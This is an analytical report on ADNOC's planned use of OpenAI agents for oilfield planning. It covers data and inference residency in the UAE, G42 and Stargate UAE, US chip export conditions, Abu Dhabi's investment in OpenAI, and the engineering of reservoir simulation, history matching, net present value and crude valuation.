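A newer OpenAI model could further reduce the work of connecting software, if ADNOC uses it. Franzen (2026) reports in *Welcome to the AGI era* that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, can operate browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs through the screen, much as a person does, so developers don't have to build a connection to each one. But controlling a simulator this way would make permissions harder to set. A connector can be limited to reading results, while an agent using the screen may be able to press any button its account allows.

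Evaluations will probably take longer to build than connectors. When an agent fixes a bug, software can often test the repair in minutes. In the drilling example, ADNOC would have to wait 320 days to compare the forecast with actual production, and the results of a plan for a whole field can take decades to emerge. Engineers could instead give the agent the data available in, say, 2015 and ask it to choose between two schedules from that year. They know what happened under the schedule ADNOC chose, but they would have to estimate the results of the other one with the same kind of simulation that the agent relies on.

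In return, ADNOC may get a say in how the product develops. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at Gartner, told TechTarget that OpenAI would probably offer its customers early access to new features and unusual access to its engineers. Mark Beccue of Omdia doubted this would be enough to win over large companies, because established suppliers have had years to earn those companies' trust and also provide databases and computing. ADNOC already buys from Microsoft, so it can compare Microsoft with OpenAI.

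OpenAI has a reason to make the project succeed, since a working system at ADNOC would help it sell to other oil companies. The undisclosed contract would determine whether those companies could also use the connectors and tests that ADNOC helped develop.

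## G42's role and Abu Dhabi's financial ties to OpenAI

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He also chairs MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that owns shares in OpenAI, so he heads both ADNOC's computing supplier and a shareholder in its software supplier.

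### Computers and consultants

The companies have not published a list of Inception42's tasks at ADNOC. The best guide is WAM's description, in Gulf News, of the five-year agreement that Inception42 and OpenAI signed the same day. Under that agreement, OpenAI will provide models and engineers to large UAE organisations, and Inception42 will provide applied AI skills and consultants. At ADNOC, Inception42's work could include writing connectors for oilfield software or training staff. OpenAI's engineers and AIQ do similar work, so ADNOC will need to know which of the three has to fix a fault, such as an agent reading the wrong pressure data.

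G42 also has AI infrastructure in France and at least four American states, so a promise to use its computers would not by itself keep ADNOC's data in the UAE. The promise to run inference in the UAE is narrower and more useful for that purpose.

### What stays in the UAE

OpenAI started offering inference residency in the UAE in August 2026. The UAE was the third region to get it, after the United States and Europe, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*. The service is open to organisations that use ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu, and to API customers, who build their own software on OpenAI's models.

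A customer with data residency in the UAE has its saved files and conversations stored there, but the model that answers its questions may run in another country. If the customer adds inference residency, the model also runs in the UAE, on GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation in AI. The table shows how the rules in OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* apply to a customer that has both.

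| Data or processing | Location |
|---|---|
| Saved prompts, files and model outputs, including backups | UAE |
| The model's calculations on GPUs | UAE |
| Extracting text from PDF and Word files | May be abroad |
| Routing requests and coordinating steps between services | May be abroad |
| Logins, billing, usage statistics and logs without content | May be abroad |
| Anything sent to an outside app, MCP server or web search | Depends on that provider's terms |

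Text extraction is the most worrying exception for an oil company. If an engineer uploads a 300-page reservoir study as a PDF, ordinary processors have to extract the study's entire text before the model can read it, and OpenAI's rules allow them to do this in another country. OpenAI says it automatically deletes data it holds temporarily abroad once it no longer needs them. ADNOC could avoid the problem by extracting the text on its own machines first.

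Connections to outside software create another gap. If an agent queries a seismic-data service in Texas, the query leaves the UAE, and whatever terms ADNOC has with that service govern the answer.

These rules cover ChatGPT and do not mention Frontier, so they may not apply to ADNOC's agents. They also exclude ChatGPT's "workspace agents", and any feature not yet generally available, from workspaces with UAE inference residency. ADNOC will probably use the models through the API or under custom contract terms. OpenAI tells customers who want stricter limits to ask about its plans to keep more processing in one region, which suggests that its standard service does not yet do this.

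Running models locally has also meant using older ones. At the August launch, UAE customers could use only GPT-5.2. OpenAI had added GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna by late October, and the rest of the GPT-5.6 family, including GPT-5.6 Sol, by late November. OpenAI had launched Sol in June (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), so UAE customers waited at least four months for it. By the time they got it, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra elsewhere. ADNOC, the first energy company to deploy OpenAI's "frontier technology", may have negotiated earlier access. If it has not, it will be using a model from the previous generation.

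### Access to the data and the law

Neither kind of residency determines who can open the data. If an OpenAI engineer in San Francisco has permission to view logs stored in Abu Dhabi, the engineer can read them without moving them. The engineers OpenAI sends to its customers could also see a lot of ADNOC's data in their daily work.

G42's technicians, who maintain the machines, may also have access to the data. Encryption protects the files on a stolen disk, but a model has to work on readable data, so the text is briefly unencrypted in memory. Some AI chips can prevent the machine's operator from reading that memory. It is not publicly known whether ADNOC's installation will use this feature.

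To run a model in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to put the model's weights on machines there. The weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and OpenAI keeps them secret because anyone who copied them could run the model without paying. It therefore has good reason to restrict what G42's staff can do on those machines, and some of those restrictions would also protect ADNOC.

UAE law applies to computers in the UAE, but US law may also apply to the data on them. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a warrant or similar order can require a US company to hand over data it controls, even if they are stored abroad. For example, US prosecutors investigating an oil trade might want an agent's records of how ADNOC had valued the cargo. If OpenAI held the records, prosecutors could seek an order against OpenAI, but UAE law might forbid the company to comply. If only G42 or ADNOC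 held them, or if ADNOC alone had the encryption key, OpenAI would have little to hand over.

The Abu Dhabi government owns ADNOC, so the company has less to fear from the UAE's own authorities. Its foreign partners might be less comfortable with having data from shared fields on machines that the national security adviser's company runs.

### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE, the data centre that G42 is building for OpenAI on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi, is planned to have a capacity of 1 gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and to cost $30 billion. It is the first phase of a 5-gigawatt campus that the presidents of the UAE and the United States unveiled in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the campus the largest such deployment outside the United States and described G42 as leading it. Under the plan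 announced that month, OpenAI and Oracle would operate the first cluster, and Nvidia would supply its Grace Blackwell GB300 systems.

The first 200 megawatts, a fifth of Stargate UAE, were due in 2026. In June TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the campus's first phase should be operating before the end of the year. In August tbreak, citing another news site, wrote that Stargate was starting to come online in stages. But Reuters in September and IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026), a newswire item, on 17 November still described the 200 megawatts as yet to come. These later reports make it unlikely that the full 200 megawatts were running when ADNOC signed, though a smaller part might have been.

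Whether ADNOC's agents will run at Stargate is not public. The WAM article mentions only "in-country inference infrastructure". It places the computing for the government's permit-checking project on GPUs in UAE data centres, but does not name the data centres. OpenAI has offered local inference since August, so it must have been using another site, an early part of Stargate, or both. ADNOC could start at one site and move to Stargate later, possibly without its engineers noticing.

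ADNOC would be a small tenant, because it does not need a gigawatt of power to plan oil fields. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, has said the finished centre will be able to connect every government agency and business in the country to the most advanced models.

### Iran's threat and the change of plan

In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target. The video included a map of the site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location had not been public, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the complex is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been a target in the war.

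The Reuters report does not describe any strike on Stargate. State-backed companies kept building the campus after taking steps to protect workers at the height of the war, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an article in the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية.

The plans for the rest of the campus have changed more. Reuters spoke to six people who knew of a revision, including an American official and a Western diplomat, and four of them said the UAE would now probably spread the data centres around the country instead of putting them all on one 26-square-kilometre site. Officials were considering building some underground and putting the most sensitive, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. The redesign also includes missile and drone interceptors and jamming equipment. Stargate would stay where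 it is, with added protection.

G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's details for security and resilience. This is compatible with the sources' account, since a company can keep the first phase on schedule while redesigning the others. Reuters could not determine how close officials were to a final plan or how the changes would affect the project's cost and timetable.

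Keeping inference in one country leaves ADNOC with fewer backups if the war damages a data centre. If a missile cuts the power to a site in Abu Dhabi, a customer that has to stay in the UAE can switch only to another site there, which the same attack might also hit, while a customer without residency limits can switch to computers in Europe. Amazon, which had several sites in the Gulf, was still reporting disruption to its cloud services there in September, six months after the attacks.

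How much disruption an outage would cause depends on what the agents do. A team drawing up a 20-year field plan can wait a week. If agents also help match production with refinery capacity and tankers, people will have to take over within hours, so they will need to stay in practice. ADNOC could arrange an emergency exception to let some requests run abroad, but it would have to decide in advance which data it was willing to send.

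### American conditions on the chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, so G42 needs American permission to equip its data centres. Its links with China have made that permission hard to get. In January 2024 the chairman of a US House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider export controls on G42, alleging ties to Chinese military and intelligence-linked companies. G42 denied wrongdoing and said it had sold its Chinese investments and was removing Chinese equipment. In April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company.

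The two governments later made this separation part of a broader deal. According to the Reuters report, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. It attached security and reporting requirements and said it would monitor whether G42 met them.

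American law generally keeps the details of export licences confidential, and outsiders learn them when the company or the department announces them. It is therefore uncertain how many chips G42 may import in late 2026. The broad conditions are clearer, and as of September Reuters still described access to the chips as part of an exchange in which the UAE stays away from Chinese AI.

A future American government could tighten those terms. If it refused new licences, ADNOC could keep using the chips already in Abu Dhabi, but G42 would struggle to expand or replace failed parts, and newer models might need hardware it could not buy. An order barring OpenAI from serving customers in the UAE would do more immediate damage, because OpenAI would have to withdraw its models.

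### MGX and OpenAI's search for money

MGX, whose founding partners were G42 and the state investor Mubadala, first invested in OpenAI in 2024. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new cash. MGX co-led the round, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026), but the amount it contributed is not clear.

MGX invests outside money as well as the emirate's own. Its latest fund closed at $49 billion in July. Dina (2026) reported in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* that MGX had raised money from outside investors for the first time and was already investing some of the fund in OpenAI.

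OpenAI was raising money when it signed with ADNOC. It had started in September, planning to raise up to $30 billion at a valuation of up to $1.5 trillion. On 5 October Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was in talks with the American asset manager BlackRock and with MGX and other UAE funds, and that the UAE funds might together invest as much as $10 billion. The valuation was by then about $1.4 trillion before the new money, according to *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI had set the price itself and had no lead investor, although investors usually propose terms and one of them negotiates the price.

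On 6 November, four days after the ADNOC signing, investors transferred $11 billion to OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, sources told Bloomberg. The sources did not name the investors. Deutscher reported that another $9 billion might follow within weeks. *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方*, published by the Chinese business site 钛媒体, reported the same day that a UAE group including MGX had promised billions of dollars and would probably be the round's largest investor. The Japanese company SoftBank and the investment firm Coatue were each discussing hundreds of millions. Abu Dhabi money therefore probably went into the round, but the amount remains unconfirmed.

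If UAE investors had supplied the entire $11 billion, they would have received only about 0.9% of OpenAI at this valuation. MGX may have received more in the March round, in which investors bought about 14% of the company, but it shared that stake with Nvidia, Amazon and about two dozen others. There is no indication in these figures that Abu Dhabi can direct OpenAI's decisions through its shares.

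The stake gives the emirate a reason to want OpenAI to succeed. OpenAI's valuation rose by almost half between March and November, and a prominent customer in a new industry may help it persuade investors that the price is fair. The ADNOC contract is unlikely to add much to OpenAI's revenue. Net annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of September, so even a contract worth $100 million a year would have added only 0.2%. Abu Dhabi matters much more to OpenAI as a source of capital and a place to build data centres than as a customer. The company has over $665 billion in commitments for chips and data centres, according to a July report cited by Deutscher.

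ADNOC will pay for OpenAI's software and G42's computers. G42 and Mubadala helped found the investor that owns part of OpenAI, and both were already using OpenAI's data residency service in 2025, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*. None of the reports on the fundraising links it to ADNOC's contract. The close timing doesn't show whether one was a condition of the other or OpenAI's chief executive simply dealt with several matters on one trip.

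### Local control or dependence

ADNOC has a good case that the arrangement gives it more control over its data. It wants to use some of the best AI models available, and no oil company could build comparable models alone. Without in-country inference, ADNOC would have to send reservoir data abroad or do without those models. Under the arrangement, the most sensitive step, in which the model processes ADNOC's data, takes place in the UAE, on infrastructure run by a company under the national security adviser. In a dispute with OpenAI, the UAE could secure the machines and the stored data.

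Supporters can also point to Abu Dhabi's bargaining power. OpenAI wants the emirate's capital, land and electricity, so mistreating the state's largest business would be risky. At Stargate's launch, Ellison said the project set "a new standard for digital sovereignty", and SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, called it a sovereign AI platform, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). Both men had an interest in the project, which they were helping to build or finance, but they may still be right.

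The arrangement can be described as dependence because ADNOC can hold its own data but cannot make a GPT model, inspect how one works, or keep using one if OpenAI withdraws it. OpenAI decides which models reach the UAE and when, as the slow arrival of GPT-5.6 Sol showed, and the US government decides which chips do. In exchange for those chips, the UAE gave up Chinese AI, the obvious alternative if relations with the United States worsened.

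ADNOC would also grow more dependent on Frontier as it used it more. In the first year, it could drop Frontier and go back to its old planning methods. After five years, its engineers might have built hundreds of agents and lost the habit of preparing a field plan without them. If OpenAI then doubled its price, leaving could cost more than paying the increase. On this view, the state's shares would add to the problem, because managers at ADNOC might hesitate to criticise or replace a supplier whose success enriches their owner, and the stake would be too small for the owner to overrule that supplier.

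The claim about a single supplier is the weakest part of this case. ADNOC has a 2025 agreement with Microsoft to develop agents, and AIQ designed its own system to work with models from different suppliers. Frontier's connectors use an open standard, so ADNOC could reuse many of them with another model if its contract allows. MGX also owns shares in OpenAI's rivals Anthropic and xAI, so Abu Dhabi would not necessarily lose as an investor if ADNOC switched.

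All of these alternatives are American, however. ADNOC can keep using Microsoft's agents to protect itself if OpenAI raises its prices or releases a bad model, but it has no comparable protection against a change of US policy, which could affect every American supplier at once. ADNOC therefore has a good deal of control over where its data are, but much less over whether the technology stays available.

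The effect of Abu Dhabi's stake in OpenAI is harder to judge. A state that owns shares in a supplier may be lenient with it, or may use its access to demand better service. Abu Dhabi's stake is probably too small for either effect to be strong, but the personal ties are closer than the size of the stake suggests. The crown prince watched the signing, and a brother of the president chairs the investor.

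### What records could settle

OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027, and its prospectus will be the most useful new document on ownership. American rules require a company to name every shareholder with more than 5%. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, so MGX may hold too little to be named. The prospectus should also describe OpenAI's largest obligations, which could include what it owes G42 for computing. It will probably not include the ADNOC contract, because companies generally have to publish only contracts that are material to their whole business.

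ADNOC's accounts are less likely to be informative, because the parent company is not listed, although several of its subsidiaries are, and it can include a software contract in a much larger total. Presight, the G42 company that owns most of AIQ, trades on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange and must report dealings with related parties. Its accounts could show whether AIQ's income from ADNOC falls as Frontier takes over some of the work.

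The contract would show who may read the logs, which company holds them, what happens if an American court demands them, and what data ADNOC can take with it when it leaves. An independent audit of the network traffic could check whether reservoir studies stay in the UAE while the system extracts their text.

ADNOC's purchasing files might show whether the investment influenced its choice of supplier, which a share register would not. The files would contain any rival bids, the scores ADNOC's engineers gave them, and the date ADNOC chose OpenAI, which outsiders could compare with the dates of the fundraising talks.

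## How agents would plan a field and value its oil

To plan a field, engineers build a computer model of the rock, test drilling plans on it, and choose the one that should earn the most. ADNOC expects agents to cut this work from months to hours, but whether they can depends on what takes up that time now.

### From seismic surveys to a geological model

Engineers first use seismic surveys and well measurements to trace the rock layers and faults between wells and to estimate the depth at which oil gives way to water. They then divide the reservoir into a grid of a few thousand to several million cells and give each cell values for properties such as porosity, the share of the rock that is open space, and permeability, which measures how easily fluids flow through the rock. For cells that no well passes through, geologists estimate the values from seismic data, statistics and their knowledge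 of how such rock forms.

These values determine how much oil the reservoir holds:

oil in place = rock volume × reservoir share × porosity × oil saturation ÷ shrinkage factor

The reservoir share is the fraction of the rock that is good enough to produce from. Oil saturation is the fraction of the pore space that contains oil instead of water or gas. The last factor corrects for the oil shrinking as gas bubbles out of it on the way to the surface.

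A layer 10 kilometres long, 5 kilometres wide and 20 metres thick holds about 580 million barrels of oil if 80% of it is usable, the porosity is 20%, oil fills 75% of the pores and the shrinkage factor is 1.3. If the porosity is really 17%, the layer holds 87 million fewer barrels.

Modellers' choices also affect estimates of how much oil a field holds. In *Impact of modelling decisions and rock typing schemes on oil in place*, Al Breiki, Geiger and Corbett studied a giant Middle Eastern reservoir in carbonate, a family of rocks that includes limestone. Their estimates of its oil depended on how they sorted the rock into types and how they set the initial mix of fluids.

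Engineers therefore build many versions of the geological model, called an ensemble, and report a range. JPT's *Before the First Well*, written mostly by staff of the oilfield services company Halliburton, describes the usual format of P90, P50 and P10 estimates. The field has a 90% chance of exceeding the P90 volume, a 50% chance of exceeding the P50 volume and a 10% chance of exceeding the P10 volume. A company that sized its plant for the P10 volume would probably build it too large.

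### Simulation and history matching

The geological model describes the reservoir before production begins, and a reservoir simulation calculates how it changes during production. The simulation moves forward in steps of days or weeks, and at each step it solves for the pressure and the amounts of oil, gas and water in every cell. More fluid flows between neighbouring cells when the rock is more permeable, the pressure difference is larger or the fluid is thinner. Because each cell affects its neighbours, the simulator has to solve the equations for all the cells together.

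Once a field is producing, engineers can check and correct the model through history matching. They simulate the years since production began and compare the results with the recorded pressures and flows. If water reached a well two years earlier than in the simulation, the model may be missing a permeable channel between that well and one where the company injects water. The engineers add the channel and run the simulation again.

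History matching can take many runs. *Assisted history matching and uncertainty analysis workflow for a large oilfield* describes a Middle Eastern field where engineers adjusted properties such as permeability across the whole field and completed 260 cases without finding a good match. They got good matches only when they also adjusted permeability separately in the regions around the wells.

A model that matches past production can still forecast badly because its errors can offset each other. A model with too little oil and too much permeability might reproduce ten years of production correctly, then predict that the field will run dry too early. According to *History matching under geological constraints*, uncertainty about fractures and where the oil lay in another giant carbonate field in the region affected both the match and the forecast for a planned injection of gas and water.

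For this reason, engineers on large fields often match an ensemble of models. *Key Learnings from Application of Ensemble-Based Modelling on Three Giant Carbonate Oilfields* describes one such project in Abu Dhabi. Engineers built a set of equally probable models for each field and adjusted them until they reproduced past production reasonably well. They then simulated several development scenarios on the ensemble and calculated the range of financial results for each. The models also showed where earlier wells had most likely left oil behind.

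### Wells, surface plants and net present value

Planners next decide how many wells to drill, where to put them and in what order. Some wells produce oil, and others inject water or gas to keep up the pressure in the reservoir. The planners also choose the size and location of the surface plants. These decisions interact, since a large plant wastes money if the wells cannot fill it.

ADNOC's Umm Shaif project gives an idea of the scale. In July 2026 the company decided to spend $6.2 billion to produce the gas above the oil in this offshore field. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *ADNOC to unlock natural gas at Umm Shaif field in Abu Dhabi*, ADNOC expects to produce more than 600 million cubic feet a day. Offshore's *ADNOC announces FID for $6.2 billion Umm Shaif gas cap development project* lists a platform with compressors to raise the gas pressure, separation and processing facilities,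 undersea pipelines, and a new treatment unit on Das Island.

The construction contracts come to about $5.1 billion. The 14 wells cost $365 million, or $26 million each, which is only 6% of the total, but badly placed wells would leave the rest of the equipment underused. Taking out gas can reduce the pressure that drives oil toward its wells. Wood Mackenzie's *An ADNOC trilogy (part 3)* called developing Umm Shaif's oil and gas together inherently complicated.

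To compare plans, engineers calculate each one's net present value (NPV), which counts money received later as worth less than money received now:

NPV = Σ (Rₜ − Oₜ − Kₜ) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ, summed over the years t = 0, 1, 2, … T

Here Rₜ is the revenue in year t, Oₜ is the cost of running the field, including taxes, and Kₜ is the spending on wells and plants. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return the company could expect from other investments of similar risk.

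Suppose two plans each cost $2 billion at the start and bring in $4 billion after running costs. Plan 1 earns $500 million a year for 8 years, and plan 2 earns $250 million a year for 16 years. At a discount rate of 10%, plan 1 has an NPV of about $667 million, while plan 2 has an NPV of minus $44 million. The company would make more by investing plan 2's money elsewhere at 10% a year.

When the geology is uncertain, planners calculate the NPV of each plan in every model of the ensemble. They may prefer a plan with a slightly lower average NPV if it loses much less in the worst cases. They also need to allow for what they will learn as they drill. *A two-stage stochastic programming framework for oil and gas exploration well portfolio* (2026) deals with exploration wells, where early results can change the value of later wells. Its method chooses an initial set of wells and revises the remaining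 choices once the results come in. Planners can do the same for a field, leaving the last ten wells undecided until the first ten are producing.

### What takes months

Much of the delay may come from waiting between simulations. NVIDIA's *24/7 Simulation Loops* (2026) attributes delays to two kinds of waiting. A simulation often finishes at night or while the engineer is busy, so the results sit unread. An experienced person then has to study them before deciding what to change in the next run. According to NVIDIA, work that should take 24 hours often takes several days.

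If a study needs 30 rounds, and each takes one day of simulation and two days of waiting, it lasts 90 days. Agents that started each new round immediately would shorten it to 30 days. To finish in hours, ADNOC would also need fewer rounds or much faster simulations.

NVIDIA, which sells the chips for such work, tried a team of agents on Brugge, a standard test model. One agent suggested ways to search for the best positions for 30 wells, another criticised the suggestions, and others ran the simulations and summarised the results. The company did not report how much the NPV improved or how long engineers would have taken.

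An agent can also save time setting up a simulation, which involves long input files or code with strict rules. *Talking to your simulator* (Lie, Torben and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. A user describes a reservoir in ordinary language, and the agent writes the code, runs the simulator and corrects its own errors. It set up two simple cases in less than a minute. For a dome-shaped reservoir with 300,000 cells, it asked the user about missing details such as the thickness of the fluids, then completed a ten-year simulation. In another test, it pointed out that the user had made the grid cells narrower than the well passing through them.

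The dome model also exposed a weakness when the researchers asked three new agents to rebuild it from written descriptions. Two assumed that the fluids could not be compressed, although they could be in the original. The agent that built the original had accepted a default simulator setting without recording it, so none of the descriptions mentioned compression. Water and oil formed a complicated mixed pattern in the original, but in the incompressible versions the water ran along the bottom layer, underneath the oil. All the simulations finished without an error message.

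Lie and colleagues expect this problem to persist as agents improve, because an agent's log contains the choices it made but not the ones it inherited from the software. An ADNOC engineer who reviewed only the log of a field plan could miss an assumption that changed where the water went.

### Planning with fewer simulations

Language models may also be able to reduce the number of rounds. In *Subsurface Model Programming*, Song, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested this at the research institute of the Chinese state oil company CNPC. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 models directly edit a simulator's input files, changing rock properties or well plans much as a programmer changes code.

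In the planning test, GPT-6 Astra had to place two injection wells and two producing wells on a grid of 3,000 cells and choose their pressures over ten years. There are about 20 trillion ways to place the wells, even before choosing pressures. The model received simulation results for each plan before proposing the next, and the best of its five plans produced 1.795 million cubic metres of oil. Song and colleagues compared the model with particle swarm optimisation, a search method in which a group of trial plans gradually moves toward the best ones found so far. After 25 simulations, the best plan from that search produced 1.649 million cubic metres.

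The search had little chance to do better, since the researchers say such methods need hundreds or thousands of simulations. The task was also easier than ADNOC's because GPT-6 Astra could read the permeability of every cell, which nobody knows for a real reservoir. The test counted barrels and ignored costs, so a plan could win without having the highest NPV.

The history-matching test was larger. The cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol worked on UNISIM-IV, a public test model with 72,267 active cells. It wrote programs to trace the water's paths, then adjusted the simulated rock along the most likely ones. Over five rounds, the combined error against 7.9 years of production fell from 38.0% to 11.6%. GPT-6.1 Sol stopped two of those rounds early because the trend was already clear. In the final version, water reached one well on day 1,465 instead of day 1,358.

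Five rounds is very few for history matching, and this result is the best evidence so far that a general-purpose AI model can do a reservoir engineer's diagnostic work. The evidence would be stronger if Song and colleagues had withheld the last few years of production data and tested whether the adjusted reservoir model could predict them. ADNOC might have to wait for these AI models to become available in the UAE.

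The table shows which parts of planning agents could speed up, and which would still take time.

| Step | What an agent could do faster | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic and well data | Find, clean and compare old records | New surveys and test wells |
| Geological model | Build many versions | Judgement about rock that no well has reached |
| Simulation | Write input files and restart failed runs | The simulator's own running time |
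| History matching | Decide what to change next | Repeated runs, and choosing among models that fit equally well |
| Wells and surface plants | Propose and compare layouts | Further simulations and contractors' quotes |
| Approval | Draft documents and answer questions | Decisions by managers and partners |

More computing cannot replace missing data. If a plan depends on whether a fault blocks the flow of oil, ADNOC may have to spend months drilling a well on the other side and measuring the pressure. An agent might not notice the question at all. JPT warns that an agent cannot recognise a geological possibility that nobody put into the models.

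Approval depends on other companies too. ExxonMobil and a subsidiary of Japan's Inpex backed the expansion of Upper Zakum, a giant offshore field, according to Offshore Energy's *AI and clean tech enabling oil boost and emission cuts*. Each partner has its own engineers and its own view of future prices, and will probably want to check an agent's plan. Drilling and construction follow approval. At Umm Shaif, the drilling programme lasts 18 months and ADNOC expects the first production by 2030, so saving several months of planning would shorten the whole project modestly.

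### Fast approximate models

Simulation time is the hardest obstacle to planning a field in hours. According to *Sequential Physics-Constrained Neural Operator Forward Modeling for the Norne Reservoir System* (2026), a paper on a Norwegian field, one industrial simulation takes hours to days, and history matching and similar work require 1,000 to 100,000 of them. Even at four hours each, 1,000 simulations would take 100 computers 40 hours.

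Engineers have long saved time by simplifying the model. JPT's *Field-Development-Plan Optimization of a Giant Field for Recovery Improvement* (2015) describes how they tested drilling plans on detailed models of small sections of a 1,200-square-kilometre field off Abu Dhabi, then put the findings into a model of the whole field. *A Coarsening Approach to the Troll Aquifer Model* (2025) instead merged small cells into larger ones in a model of a Norwegian aquifer, which made a 530-step search for better well positions practical. The first large improvement came around step 265, so stopping after 200 steps to save time would have missed it.

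A surrogate model saves far more time. Engineers run the full simulator on a range of well plans and rock properties, then train a neural network to predict the results. The network estimates the answer from these examples in seconds or less, without solving the flow equations.

Several recent surrogates simulate underground carbon dioxide storage, which involves much the same physics. *Adaptive Physics Transformer with Fused Global-Local Attention for Subsurface Energy Systems* (2026) compared one with ECLIPSE, a widely used commercial simulator. On a model with four wells and about a million cells, ECLIPSE took 15.9 hours and the surrogate took 8 seconds.

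Such speeds make some calculations practical for the first time. *Multimodal Auto-regressive Transformer Surrogate for Modeling Variable Operations and Quantifying Uncertainty* (2026) describes fitting a storage model to measurements by following 20 chains of small random changes. The shortest of three runs took 34,400 iterations, each with 20 model evaluations, and finished in 4.3 hours. A full simulation takes 13 minutes on 32 processor cores, so running one for each evaluation, one after another, would have taken about 17 years.

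*Deep Learning-Accelerated Surrogate Optimization for High-Dimensional Well Control in Stress-Sensitive Reservoirs* (2026) reports cutting the search for the best operating settings for oil wells from one or two days to one or two minutes. The researchers then ran the chosen settings through the full simulator and found only small differences in total production. That time saving excludes the simulations needed to train the network. ADNOC would have to run these for each field and repeat at least some of them whenever new wells changed its understanding of the rock. A plan in hours is therefore most plausible for a field that already has a good model and a trained network.

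A surrogate's errors can be hard to spot. The carbon-storage surrogate that took 8 seconds made its largest errors at the edges of the spreading gas, and the errors grew as the gas moved outward over 30 years. In an oil field, an error at the edge of the injected water could make a surrogate predict the wrong year for the water to reach a well.

Optimisation makes this worse, because it tends to find plans whose value the surrogate overestimates. *Reduced-Space Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization of Process Simulation Models* (2026) found in tests on industrial process plants that methods relying only on the surrogate chose worse designs when the surrogate was wrong about where the best design lay. Using the surrogate for most of the search and the full simulator for the rest gave better results. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that an AI system call the full simulator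 whenever a case lies outside the surrogate's training examples.

An agent could manage this well if ADNOC set it up to. For example, it might use a surrogate to score 10,000 plans in an afternoon, run the best 20 through the full simulator overnight, and give the engineers the results the next day. That would take longer than a few hours but far less than months.

### Valuing crude before production

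Refiners value crude for the fuels they can make from it, so light crude with little sulphur usually sells for more than heavy crude with a lot. A laboratory analysis called an assay measures these properties and shows how much of each product a crude yields. Refiners use assays to choose crudes and plan their operations, as Intertek's *Crude Oil Assay* (2013) explains.

For oil still in the ground, planners can analyse samples from the wells and use the reservoir simulation to estimate how much will come up and when. They then forecast product prices for the month the oil will reach a refinery, add up the value of the products, and subtract the costs of refining and transport. The result is what a barrel should fetch at the export terminal. The table shows this calculation for two invented crudes, a light one from reservoir A and a heavier one from reservoir B. About 5% of each barrel is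 burned as refinery fuel or lost.

| Per barrel of crude | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol, at $90 a barrel | 30% = $27.00 | 20% = $18.00 |
| Diesel and jet fuel, at $100 | 50% = $50.00 | 45% = $45.00 |
| Fuel oil, at $50 | 15% = $7.50 | 30% = $15.00 |
| Refining cost | −$7.50 | −$11.00 |
| Shipping cost | −$3.00 | −$3.00 |
| Value at the terminal | $74.00 | $64.00 |

To decide which oil to produce, ADNOC would also subtract the cost of lifting each barrel and processing it at the field.

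A general rise in oil prices would hardly affect the choice between the two. If every product sold for $10 more, both crudes would gain $9.50 and A would still be worth $10 more than B. But if petrol fell to $80 and fuel oil rose to $70, A would stay at $74 and B would rise to $68, narrowing the gap to $6. The choice therefore depends most on the forecast of this gap, which may be easier to predict than the price of Brent in a war.

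Shipping can also change the ranking. If no suitable tanker is free for B's crude and the storage tanks are nearly full, ADNOC may have to reduce B's output whatever its price. If traders have already promised a cargo of B to a customer, cutting production could force ADNOC to pay compensation or buy replacement oil.

### Linear programming

Oil companies already make many of these decisions together, using a method called linear programming. The planner writes down a quantity to maximise, such as profit, and a list of limits, such as the capacity of each refinery unit. The relationships must all be linear, so doubling an input doubles its effect. Software then finds the combination of decisions that gives the highest profit within those limits.

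Concawe (2025), a research body of the European refining industry, says refiners around the world use linear programming. Its own model treats European refining as one large region and has more than 6,500 variables and nearly 7,000 equations. The solution shows how much of each crude to process, which limits are holding back profit, and the marginal value of each of these limits, which is the extra profit from relaxing it by one unit.

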